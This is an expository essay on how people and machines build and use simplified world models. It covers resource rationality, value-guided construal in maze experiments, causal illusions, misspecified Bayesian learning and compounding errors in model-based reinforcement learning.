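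The same reasoning applies to repeated choices between two options. If one option pays off 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, people often choose the first about 70 per cent of the time. They then win on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of choices, although they could win on 70 per cent by always choosing the better option. Lieder and Griffiths describe a 2014 analysis by Vul and colleagues, which assumed that people imagine possible outcomes before they choose. It found that a person gets the most reward per unit of time by imagining just one outcome if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining. Someone who chooses this way picks the better option about 70 per cent of the time. Higher stakes justify imagining more outcomes, and in experiments people do choose the better option more often as payments rise.

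Lieder and Griffiths suggest redefining "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality instead of from logic or probability theory. An answer could then be false and still not be biased. The new definition would not make anyone's answers more accurate, so it is safer to keep the two standards separate and say which one a person has failed to meet.

### Choosing what to represent

Most work on resource rationality concerns how people decide. Ho, Abel and colleagues applied the idea to the world model itself in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022). In earlier theories of planning, people represent the whole task and then save effort by considering fewer courses of action. Ho and colleagues proposed that people also choose which parts of the task to represent, and called the simplified representation a *construal*.

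They treat a task as a collection of causes and effects. In a furnished room, for example, walking into the couch stops a person, and pulling the coffee table moves it. Each such relationship φᵢ assigns a number to every possible next state, s′, given the present state, s, and the action, a. A construal c includes some of these relationships and leaves out the rest. The construed transition model is

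P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(s′ | s, a), for every φᵢ in c

The person multiplies the effects they have included and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. If they leave out the effect of an obstacle, they can walk through it in their model. The states, actions and rewards stay the same as in the real task.

The person then finds the best plan, π_c, according to this model. But the value of the plan depends on what happens in the real world. Someone who represents the coffee table but not the couch may plan to pull the table backwards across the room, and then stumble over the couch. Ho and colleagues therefore define the *value of representation* as

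VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where U(π_c) is the utility of following the plan in the real task, and |c| is the number of relationships in the construal. They call a construal that maximises this value a *value-guided construal*.

### A maze with three obstacles

Suppose a person has to cross a maze that contains obstacles A, B and C. The person loses 1 point for each step and 1 point for each obstacle they include in their mental model of the maze. A is on the direct route to the goal. Someone who leaves A out of their model keeps bumping into it before getting past, and needs 20 steps. Someone who includes it goes around and needs 10. B and C are elsewhere and don't affect the number of steps. Later, the person has to reach a second goal behind B, and A is no longer in the way.

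| Obstacles represented | Steps to first goal | Value | Steps to second goal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | −20 | 18 | −18 |
| A | 10 | −11 | 18 | −19 |
| B | 20 | −21 | 12 | −13 |
| A and B | 10 | −12 | 12 | −14 |
| A, B and C | 10 | −13 | 12 | −15 |

For the first goal, the best construal includes only A. It is false because it allows the person to walk through B and C, but the person never tries to. A complete model would lead to the same route but lose 2 more points.

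If the person keeps this construal for the second goal, omitting B makes the route 6 steps longer. An agent can reuse a transition model when its goals change, but a person who plans with a construal loses some of that advantage. An ideal planner would form a new construal for each goal, so the theory makes a testable prediction about when people will pay attention to B.

The theory also permits errors that do some harm. If leaving out C lengthened the route by half a step on average, including C would still not be worth a point, so an ideal planner would leave it out every time.

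### What people remembered

Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes on 11-by-11 grids. In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes that had seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. People generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that a value-guided construal would include.

These ratings depend on people's impressions of their own attention, and people might also notice an obstacle simply because they pass it. To deal with these problems, Ho and colleagues ran later experiments in which they hid the obstacles once people started to move, so that people had to plan the whole route in advance. They also designed four mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. In one version, 78 people then saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which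 was correct. The theory predicted both how often they were right and how confident they were.

Two control groups did not have to plan. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. Another group of 80 followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along routes that earlier participants had taken. Ho and colleagues used these groups' memories to estimate the effects of seeing a maze and moving through it. When they accounted for those effects, they found that value-guided construal still helped predict what the planners remembered.

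In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them. The theory also predicted which obstacles people would reveal and how long they would look at them. Ho and colleagues then compared it with ten alternative explanations, including distance from the route and several kinds of step-by-step search. For each of their nine measures, removing value-guided construal from the combined statistical model worsened the fit the most or second most of all the factors.

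This is good evidence that people pay attention selectively and that usefulness for planning affects what they select, but weaker evidence that they find the best construal. To work out the predictions, Ho and colleagues had a computer try every possible set of obstacles (2⁷ = 128 sets for seven obstacles), plan a route with each and test it in the full maze. They did not suggest that people do this, and they left open how people find a good construal.

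### Building the model along the way

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) argue in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that this gap is serious. A person can't calculate exactly how good a construal is without testing it against the full task, which takes more work than planning without simplifying.

In an alternative account, people build the model while they use it. Someone planning a route through a maze starts with a model that contains only the start, the goal and the walls common to every maze. They plan a path and trace it in their imagination, checking each next square against the maze in front of them. If they find an obstacle there, they add it to the model and plan a new path from that point. They gradually forget obstacles they no longer need.

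In the three-obstacle maze, a just-in-time planner would head for the first goal, come across A, add it to their construal and go around it. They would end up with the best construal without having compared any alternatives. The two theories make different predictions when two routes look equally short and A blocks only one of them. An ideal planner would always represent A, while a just-in-time planner would represent it only after setting off towards it, which might happen half the time.

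Chen and colleagues reanalysed the nine experiments of Ho and colleagues. On the memory test, Chen's theory and value-guided construal did about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The difference was larger when people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse. In two experiments of this kind, the correlations with what people uncovered were 0.88 and 0.95 for Chen's theory, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal.

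Chen and colleagues also designed a new experiment to separate the theories. People saw a ball above an array of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. The ball was sure to hit some obstacles that did not affect which bucket it landed in. Other obstacles strongly affected where it landed, but the ball hit them only about half the time. According to value-guided construal, people should remember the obstacles that affect the answer, but they mostly remembered the ones the ball was sure to hit. The just-in-time theory's predictions correlated with people's memories at 0.84, and those of value-guided construal at −0.65. The researchers had fixed both models' settings in an earlier experiment, so they could not adjust them to fit this result.

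The finding suggests that people represent some things that turn out not to matter and overlook some that do. It applies most clearly to displays like the ones Chen and colleagues used, which stayed still and visible while people planned. In a familiar place, people may also remember which landmarks have been useful before, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people combine this knowledge with a just-in-time search. The falling-ball task involves prediction, whereas Ho and colleagues developed their theory for planning.

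*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a way to measure how far someone departs from the ideal construal, without assuming that people achieve it. The method adds attentional biases to value-guided construal and infers which biases would explain a person's behaviour. In a driving example, an ideal planner who wants to pass another car would attend only to the two cars on the road. If a driver steers as though something else mattered, an observer can treat this as evidence of a bias in what the driver notices.

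### Can a cost be found for any error?

In the three-obstacle maze, representing A is worthwhile because it saves 10 steps and carries a penalty of 1 point. If the penalty were 11 points, representing nothing would be better, with a value of −20 instead of −21, and someone who repeatedly bumped into A would count as resource-rational. A theorist who can choose the penalty after seeing the behaviour can excuse any omission this way.

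The penalties assigned to computation and representation also affect which theory of construal describes the ideal. Chen and colleagues compared several planning methods on 40 randomly generated mazes. Under most of the penalties they tried, building the model along the way gave the best balance of short routes, little computation and few represented objects. But including every object was best when the penalty was high for computation and low for representation. Value-guided construal was best only when there was no penalty for computation and a low one for representation.

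Lieder and Griffiths recognise the danger and recommend measuring people's mental limits independently, for example with tests of memory or processing speed. If that isn't possible, they recommend judging a model by whether it predicts findings it was not designed to explain. They admit that resource-rational models are hard to refute in practice because these limits are difficult to measure.

Their best reply is that the theory predicted something new. Lieder and colleagues had a computer search for the most efficient way to choose among several gambles when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the others. It found a rule that psychologists had not described before. Someone using the rule looks only at what each gamble pays if the most likely outcome occurs, and takes the first one that pays enough. A follow-up experiment showed that people use this rule, specifically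 for the kinds of problems where it is the best one.

Researchers can also use the theory to show that people fall short of the ideal. In one set of planning problems, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and chose the same mental step as the ideal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. In some simple perceptual tasks, people collect more evidence than they should. If researchers could always make behaviour look ideal by assuming a suitable penalty for thinking, they would not report results like these.

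It is therefore much easier to refute a particular resource-rational model than the general principle. The falling-ball experiment counts against value-guided construal but not against resource rationality, because Chen and colleagues started from that principle too and also accounted for the effort of choosing a construal.

### The critics and the replies

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Davis and Marcus argued that the principle becomes meaningless if every limit of the brain counts as a constraint, because whatever the brain does would then be the best it can do. They also gave examples of errors whose harm seems to outweigh the effort saved, such as parachutists forgetting to pull their ripcords and hundreds of people dying while taking selfies. The limits of memory are not fixed by the brain's structure either, since people can greatly improve their recall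 with practice and mnemonic tricks.

Lieder and Griffiths replied that a good heuristic only has to work well on average. Deciding how much thought a problem deserves takes effort, so even an ideal mind with limited resources will sometimes think too little. This is a fair response to the selfie example, since a few disasters can't show that a habit is bad on average. They also suggested that human memory may suit the problems our ancestors faced, such as finding their way and dealing with other people, better than modern ones. That may be true, but it gives theorists another choice to make after the fact, because they can say that a heuristic that doesn't suit the present environment suited a past one.

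Bates, Sims and Jacobs objected that researchers assume different limits for different tasks: time for decisions, storage for memory, and the number of variables for reasoning. They proposed a single measure, the amount of information a system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths answered that some limits are on how much a person can compute, not how much they can represent, so one measure won't cover everything. Both points seem right, so independent measurements are as necessary as before.

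A different objection is that some errors go in the wrong direction. A person with little time might change their mind too little in response to evidence, but should still change it in the right direction. In *Can resources save rationality?*, Mandelbaum, Won and colleagues point to cases in which people's judgments move the opposite way. One is a version of the size-weight illusion, in which a single heavy box feels heavier than the same box lifted together with two light ones, so adding weight makes the load feel lighter.

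Lieder and Griffiths replied with a model in which people estimate an object's volume and density separately and then multiply them to get its weight. If people expect a typical object to be larger than the single box and denser than the three boxes together, the model gives a higher weight for the single box. The illusion is therefore compatible with sensible use of prior expectations, but researchers would have to measure separately whether people have those expectations.

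### Raising the stakes

Resource rationality predicts that if people make an error to save effort, the error should shrink when the stakes rise. This prediction doesn't require knowing the exact penalties for effort and error. In the anchoring example, suppose the person loses 100 points instead of 1 for each unit of error, but still loses 3 for each adjustment. The person should now make ten adjustments instead of three and finish about 0.03 units from the answer instead of 4, so the bias should almost disappear.

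Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this kind of prediction with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. They studied four errors: anchoring, neglecting how common something is when judging its probability, failing to think through hypothetical situations, and giving the intuitive but wrong answer to trick questions. Some students received no payment for good answers, some received ordinary laboratory payments, and others could earn 100 times the ordinary amount, which was more than a month's income.

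Students took 40 per cent longer to respond when the stakes were very high, so they were trying harder. But their answers improved only slightly or not at all, and none of the four biases came close to disappearing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people know how to reach a better answer but choose not to make the effort.

A defender of resource rationality could reply that the students didn't know a better method and couldn't invent one during the experiment. Their habits might still be the best ones to have learned, given how rarely such problems come up. But this reply relies on the effort of learning rather than the effort of thinking, and someone would have to measure that too. Researchers could test the reply by teaching students a better method and then varying the stakes. If effort holds them back, those with more to gain should use the method more often.

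## Why do wrong models survive contrary evidence?

The students in Nairobi barely improved when they could win more than a month's income. Experience does not always correct a wrong model either, even though each failed prediction is a chance to fix it. People can hold some wrong models for life, and the mathematics of learning implies that even a perfectly logical learner would keep certain errors forever.

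### Using a zip every morning

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand ordinary devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these work, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices.

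Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so it isn't just general overconfidence. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three studies with 607 people.

One likely cause of the illusion is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that everyday language encourages this. Someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The confusion may also explain why the illusion lasts. A person who pulls up a zip every morning expects it to close, and it does. Their idea of the mechanism may be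 empty or wrong, but using the zip doesn't test it.

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and rate all six again. The ratings also fell for the devices that people had not explained. Ratings tend to fall anyway when people are asked a second time, so later experiments included a comparison group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Trying to explain a zip still made people less confident that they knew how snow forms. Researchers usually assume that explaining a device exposes the gaps in a person's knowledge of that device, but a failed explanation may shake people's confidence in general. That might make them more ready to learn, but it doesn't tell them which parts of their models are wrong.

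### The patients who didn't take the pill

People also see causes where there are none. In *Illusions of causality*, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) review 20 years of their own experiments on this error. In a typical experiment, participants look through the records of 40 or 50 fictitious patients, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and whether they recovered. The participants then rate how well the drug works, from 0 to 100.

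The usual standard for a correct answer is the difference between two rates of recovery:

Δp = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

If 80 out of 100 patients recover with a drug and 80 out of 100 recover without it, the difference in recovery rates (Δp) is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the drug does nothing. But people often judge such a drug to be effective, an error called a *causal illusion*.

The illusion is stronger when recovery is common and when many patients take the drug. Suppose 80 per cent of patients recover with or without the drug. If 80 out of 100 patients take it, 64 will take it and recover, and 16 will recover without it. If 20 take it, 16 will take it and recover, and 64 will recover without it. Δp is zero in both cases, but people give extra weight to patients who take the drug and recover, and there are four times as many of them when 80 patients take it.

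In real life, people often decide how much of this evidence they will see. Someone who wants to get better takes the pill every time, so they never see what happens without it. In one experiment, participants chose which patients would receive a useless drug. When the drug had no side effects, they gave it more often and came to believe in it more strongly. This can become a cycle, because stronger belief leads people to use the treatment even more.

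The illusion can arise without wishful thinking. Matute and colleagues found similar illusions in participants who gave out the drug and in others who only watched the same sequence of patients and outcomes. They also simulated the task with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a simple learning algorithm that predicts recovery from everything present, including the drug and the general background. After each patient, it adjusts how strongly it links each of these to recovery, in proportion to the error in its prediction. At first it attributes to the drug some recoveries that would have happened anyway. As patients recover without the drug, it gradually attributes recovery to the background instead, and the illusion disappears.

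The algorithm can correct itself because "the drug does nothing" is one of the conclusions it can reach, and because its data include enough patients who didn't take the drug. Someone who takes a pill for every cold has no untreated colds to compare, so c and d are both zero and the second half of the formula is undefined.

A causal illusion can also make a real cause harder to recognize. In another experiment, participants first formed a strong or weak belief that drug A worked, though it had no effect. They then saw that patients who took A together with a new drug, B, which did work, recovered more often than untreated patients. Participants with the stronger belief in A gave B less credit for the recoveries.

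### When is the store fullest?

People who always take the pill lack the evidence they need, but people can still go wrong when the evidence is in front of them. In *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. All had studied calculus. Nearly everyone could read the graph, with 96 per cent finding the minute when most people entered and 95 per cent the minute when most left. But only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest.

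The problem requires no arithmetic. More people enter than leave until minute 13, and more leave than enter after that, so the store is fullest at minute 13. The area between the two lines is twice as large after that point as before it, so the store is emptiest at the end.

In one experiment, 29 per cent of the students wrongly thought a store was fullest at minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the *correlation heuristic*, in which people assume that a total rises and falls in the same pattern as the flow that feeds it. In a later experiment, they asked 282 students to draw how the number of people in a store would change. Of the wrong drawings, 71 per cent copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere will keep rising for as long as emissions exceed removals, just as a bath keeps filling while the tap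 runs faster than the drain, but the same reasoning leads people to think it will stop rising as soon as emissions stop rising.

Tables, bar charts and simpler numbers did not reliably help. Cronin and colleagues described a store that starts empty, with 10 people entering and 5 leaving every minute, and asked 37 other students how many people would be inside after each of the first five minutes. The correct answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, and most of them answered 5 for every minute.

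To find out whether feedback would help, the researchers told 32 students that they could leave once they had answered all four questions about the store correctly, or after an hour. An experimenter marked each wrong answer but gave no other information. Only 5 of the 32 found the minute when the store was fullest on their first attempt, and 4 of the remaining 27 on their second. By the sixth attempt 81 per cent had found it, and nobody else did before the hour ended. Some of the later successes may have been lucky guesses, since each wrong answer left fewer to try. Many students expressed disbelief when told they were wrong.

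### The closest false hypothesis

These students may have lacked the right idea. People who see their answer marked wrong can infer that they should choose a different minute, but not that totals accumulate. Statisticians have worked out what happens in an extreme version of this situation, in which a learner reasons perfectly but has a misspecified model, meaning that every hypothesis it considers is false.

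A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis. After each observation, it multiplies each probability by how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

In 1966, Robert Berk showed what such a learner comes to believe if it gives no probability to the truth. As observations accumulate, it puts all its confidence in the hypothesis that is closest to the truth, or in several if they are equally close. The relevant measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If P(x) is the true probability of outcome x and Q(x) is its probability according to the hypothesis, the divergence is

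D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

where the sum covers every possible outcome. The divergence measures how much less probable the hypothesis makes the observations than the truth does, as an average logarithm per observation. It is zero if the hypothesis matches the truth and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Consider a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a learner who is sure that the figure is either 50 or 80 per cent. The divergences are

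- for 50 per cent: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020
- for 80 per cent: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105

The log odds therefore shift in favour of 50 per cent by an average of about 0.085 nats per toss. If the learner starts out undecided and sees 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 50 per cent are e^8.45, or about 4,700 to 1. More tosses will make it even more certain that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, which is false.

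The learner doesn't notice the problem because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the learner checks only whether 50 per cent explains the tosses better than 80 per cent does. A statistician testing the 50 per cent hypothesis by itself would reject it, because a fair coin would almost never produce so many heads.

Thinking the truth very unlikely is much less harmful than ruling it out. If the learner had given 60 per cent a starting probability of one in a million, that hypothesis would typically have drawn level with 50 per cent after about 690 tosses and then pulled ahead.

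The closest hypothesis by this measure may not be the one with the nearest number. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the learner allows only 80 or 99 per cent. The learner will settle on 80 per cent, even though 99 is nearer to 90, because the divergence is 0.037 for 80 per cent and 0.144 for 99 per cent. The divergence for 99 per cent is larger because that hypothesis gives tails a probability of only 1 per cent, while tails actually comes up 10 per cent of the time.

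### Training a network

Much of machine learning follows the same logic. Engineers typically train a language model by *maximum likelihood*, which means adjusting it to make the training text as probable as possible. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually followed. The average loss is

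−Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where H(P), the entropy of the text, measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model. Reducing the loss therefore means reducing the divergence. Halbert White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood has the same limit as Berk's learner: with enough data, it leads to the closest distribution that the model can represent. If someone fits a straight line to a curve, for instance, no amount of data will make the line bend.

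Large neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so their design rarely rules out the truth as completely as a straight line does. Their lasting errors are more likely to have other causes. Training may stop before it reaches the closest fit, or many different settings of the network may fit the training data equally well but disagree on other inputs. Networks also approach the distribution of their training data, which may misrepresent the world. A large network is often like the person who takes a pill for every cold, in that it could represent the truth but its data do not single it out.

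### When beliefs choose the evidence

The coin learner only watches. Most people and many machines also act, and what they do affects what they see. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended Berk's result to this case. For a single learner with no other information to act on, they measure how badly a hypothesis θ fits by

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) D(Q_x‖Q_θ,x)

where σ(x) is how often the learner takes action x, Q_x is the true distribution of its consequences, and Q_θ,x is the distribution that the hypothesis predicts. An action that the learner never takes has a weight of zero, so a hypothesis can be badly wrong about it and still fit perfectly.

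In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, the learner's actions are best given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the evidence those actions produce as closely as its model allows. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium. The learner then has no reason to change its beliefs or its behaviour, even though its model is false.

One example comes from a story told by Tversky and Kahneman. An instructor watches students perform, praises or criticises them, and watches them perform again. The performances vary by chance around the same average, and the instructor's comments have no effect. A student who did badly will therefore probably do better next time, and one who did well will probably do worse, which is called *regression to the mean*. But the instructor assumes that each student will repeat their last performance, apart from random variation and the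 effect of the comment.

If performances follow a normal distribution, the below-average ones fall about 0.8 standard deviations below the mean on average. An instructor who criticises these students and praises the others will see the criticised students improve by about that much and the praised students get worse by the same amount. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and starts to criticise some performances that were better than average. Observing more students will not correct the mistake. An instructor who allowed for regression to the mean would learn from the same students that neither praise nor criticism makes any difference.

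A false model can still lead to good decisions. In another of their examples, workers misunderstand a progressive income tax. Suppose the rate is 20 per cent on the first £20,000 and 40 per cent on the rest, so that someone who earns £40,000 pays £12,000, or 30 per cent. A worker at that income who thinks tax is a fixed share of income will expect to keep £70 of the next £100 but will keep only £60, and so will work more than is worthwhile. Another worker assumes that tax rises with income along a single straight line. If this worker's income varies a little around £40,000, the line that fits the bills has the correct slope of 40 per cent. The worker therefore chooses the right amount of work, even though the line falsely implies that someone with no income would receive £4,000 from the government.

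### Learning to do worse

Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack showed in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018) that experience can take an overconfident person further from the best choice. A simple case has no chance in it at all. Someone's output depends on their ability, their effort e, and a number θ that measures how much effort pays off:

output = ability + θe − e²/2

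The last term is the penalty for tiredness. Output is highest when e equals θ, so a person who wants the most output will set e to what they believe θ is.

The person's true ability is 2, but they are certain that it is 4. They start with the correct value of θ, which is 3, and choose an effort of 3. They expect an output of 4 + 9 − 4.5 = 8.5 but get only 2 + 9 − 4.5 = 6.5. Because they don't doubt their ability, they conclude that effort raises output less than they thought. A θ of 2.33 would explain an output of 6.5, so next time they reduce their effort to 2.33. Output is again lower than they expected, so they lower their estimate of θ again.

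| Attempt | Believed θ and effort | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 8.50 | 6.50 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 6.72 | 6.28 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 6.30 | 6.13 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 6.14 | 6.06 |
| In the end | 2.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Each new estimate of θ is 3 − 2/e, and the estimates approach 2. At 2, the person's prediction is exactly right, although they are wrong about both their ability and θ. Their predictions have improved, but their output has fallen below the 6.5 they would still be producing if they had learned nothing and kept their effort at 3.

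Heidhues and colleagues found that underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence. If the person believed their ability was 0 instead of 4, they would overestimate θ and work too hard, but the error would be self-limiting. They would settle at an effort of about 3.56 and produce about 6.34, a loss of 0.16 instead of 0.5.

Experimenting would help the overconfident person only if they were willing to doubt their ability. Suppose they have settled at an effort of 2 and try 3 again. Their model predicts an output of 5.5, but they get 6.5. If they remain certain of their ability, no value of θ can explain the outputs at both levels of effort, so they will choose a compromise value. But if they treat both ability and θ as unknown, the two outputs are enough to show that their ability is 2 and θ is 3.

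### What feedback corrects

Unlike Berk's learner, who uses every toss of the coin, people who feel sure of an answer may stop looking at the evidence. Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel studied this in *Mental Models and Learning* (2024), using a problem in which people tend to neglect the base rate, or how common something is to begin with.

Suppose that 15 per cent of projects succeed and that a test predicts success or failure correctly 80 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 projects, 150 will succeed, and 120 of those will pass the test. The other 850 will fail, but 170 of those will also pass. A project that passes therefore has a 41 per cent (120/290) chance of success, though many people think it is 80 per cent.

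Participants faced a problem of this kind many times and saw the outcome each time. Some knew the base rate and the test's accuracy, while others had to learn from the outcomes alone. The participants with less information ended up closer to the right answer. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel concluded that people who know the figures form a wrong model, become confident in its answer, and then pay less attention to feedback. The disbelief of the students in the department-store experiment fits this explanation.

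The most effective remedies seem to change which evidence people collect or which explanations they consider. Matute and colleagues report that people usually judge a useless drug accurately when told to find out whether it works by giving it to about half of the patients. Suggesting another possible cause of recovery also weakens the illusion that the drug works. In terms of Berk's theory, this adds a hypothesis that people had left out.

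The change in behaviour that helps people test a belief about cause and effect depends on what they already do. Those who hope for a good outcome act too often and need to find out what happens when they don't. Those who fear a bad outcome may avoid the supposed cause altogether, so someone who believes that row 13 is unlucky should sit there more often to test the belief.

People also have to accept that they could be wrong. In one experiment, researchers convinced a group of teenagers that a piece of ordinary ferrite improved their physical and mental abilities. They then revealed the trick and taught the teenagers how a controlled test would have exposed it. In a later drug task, these teenagers gave the drug less often and had weaker causal illusions than an untrained group. The experiment can't separate the effect of the trick from that of the lesson. *Instruction on the Scientific Method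 Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* also supports teaching as a partial remedy.

### Should machines have causal models like ours?

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argued that machines should go beyond recognising patterns and build causal models of the world, as people do. They wanted machines to start from something like people's intuitive understanding of objects and other minds. Causal models of this kind would let a machine explain what it sees and learn from far fewer examples.

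Livesey, Goldwater and Colagiuri (2017), in *Will human-like machines make human-like mistakes?*, agreed with the central argument but urged caution. They replied that people's causal models are often wrong and hard to correct, and that people apply them to situations where they don't belong. A machine with the same abilities might have the same faults.

The overconfident worker has a causal model of this kind and would be better off without it. A machine that only recorded the output at each level of effort would get 6.5 at an effort of 3 and 6.28 at 2.33, and would go back to 3. But it would need new records whenever the work changed, whereas a machine with a correct causal model could often calculate the best effort for the new work immediately. To get that advantage without the worker's error, designers would have to let the machine revise even the parts of its model that seem most certain.

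## What goes wrong when a machine plans with a learned model?

Even a machine that is ready to revise every part of its model has to act on its current version. Engineers can study the resulting mistakes more closely than psychologists can study people's, because they can copy the machine's model, run it repeatedly and compare its predictions with what happens.

### Learning a model and using it

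In *model-based reinforcement learning*, a machine learns a transition model from experience and uses it to choose actions. Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup to a mark on a table. It starts by pushing roughly at random and records each state, action, reward and next state. Its designers then fit a transition model to these records, usually by maximum likelihood. To plan, the robot's software proposes many sequences of pushes, makes a rollout for each, adds up the predicted rewards and picks the sequence with the highest total. The robot makes the first push in that sequence, checks where the cup is and plans again. It adds the new pushes to its records, and the designers refit the model from time to time.

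*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* traces this loop to Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1990. Many later systems don't plan while they act. Instead, they train a policy on rollouts from the model, and the policy then chooses actions without using the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that such a policy can keep the model's errors even after the model is no longer in use.

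Repeating the loop corrects overestimates better than underestimates. The robot will try a push that the model overrates and record that it worked less well than predicted, but it will avoid a push that the model underrates and so learn nothing about it. Similarly, someone who avoids row 13 because they think it is unlucky never finds out whether it is. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the machine learns from a fixed set of records, so it can't correct either kind of error by trying things out.

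### Small errors that grow

Each step of a rollout starts from the state predicted by the step before, so an early error affects everything after it. Engineers call this *compounding error*.

Leaving chance aside, suppose the model's prediction is never off by more than ε when it starts from a real state. Suppose also that when the model moves two different states forward by one step, the distance between them grows by a factor of at most L. If a rollout is already a distance e_t from the real state at step t, then

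e_{t+1} ≤ L × e_t + ε

The first term is the old error carried forward, and the second is the new error. A rollout that starts from the correct state will therefore, after H steps, be off by at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^{H−1}) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the limit is simply εH.

Suppose ε is 0.01 metres and the rollout lasts 20 steps. The limit is about 1.87 metres if L is 1.2 and about 0.09 metres if L is 0.9. A pencil balanced on its point is like the first case, because a slight difference in its starting angle soon makes a large difference to its position. A marble in a bowl is like the second, because it ends up near the bottom wherever it starts.

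The direction of the errors matters too. If L is 1 and the model always predicts a position 1 centimetre too far to the left, the rollout will be 20 centimetres out after 20 steps. If each error is equally likely to be left or right, most cancel out, and the typical total is only about 4.5 centimetres (√20).

The formula gives a worst case, and engineers rarely know ε or L. They usually measure a model's average error on states like those in its training data, but a rollout that has drifted may reach unfamiliar states, where the model can be far more sensitive to small differences. Checking the real state after each action removes the accumulated error, but the robot still has to predict far enough ahead to choose well.

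The *simulation lemma* describes the damage in terms of reward. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now. The number h = 1/(1 − γ) is then roughly how many steps ahead matter, and it is also the largest possible total reward. Let δ be the largest gap, for any state and action, between the model's probability for some set of next states and the true probability. The model's estimate of a policy's total reward can then be wrong by at most

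h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved an early version of the lemma in 2002, and this exact limit dates from 2024. With δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.8 out of a possible 10 when h is 10, but about 50 out of 100 when h is 100. An error of one percentage point per step can therefore account for half of a long plan's predicted reward.

### Accurate about the wrong things

A model can predict well on average and still be useless for the task. Engineers usually train it to reduce its average prediction error, but planning requires accuracy about the things that separate good plans from bad ones, a problem called *objective mismatch*.

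Suppose two models predict images of a table, and a cup covers 1 per cent of each image. Model A has an average squared error of 0.01 everywhere. Model B's error is 0.005 on the background but 0.4 on the cup, because it never shows the cup moving. Model B's overall error is 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.4 ≈ 0.009, so it scores better than Model A, but a robot can't use it to plan how to push the cup.

In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five video models that predict what a robot's cameras will see, given the robot's movements. In simulated scenes, they compared each model's prediction of how objects would move with a baseline that repeated the first image. The best model's error was only 10.4 per cent lower than the baseline's, and two models had larger errors than the baseline.

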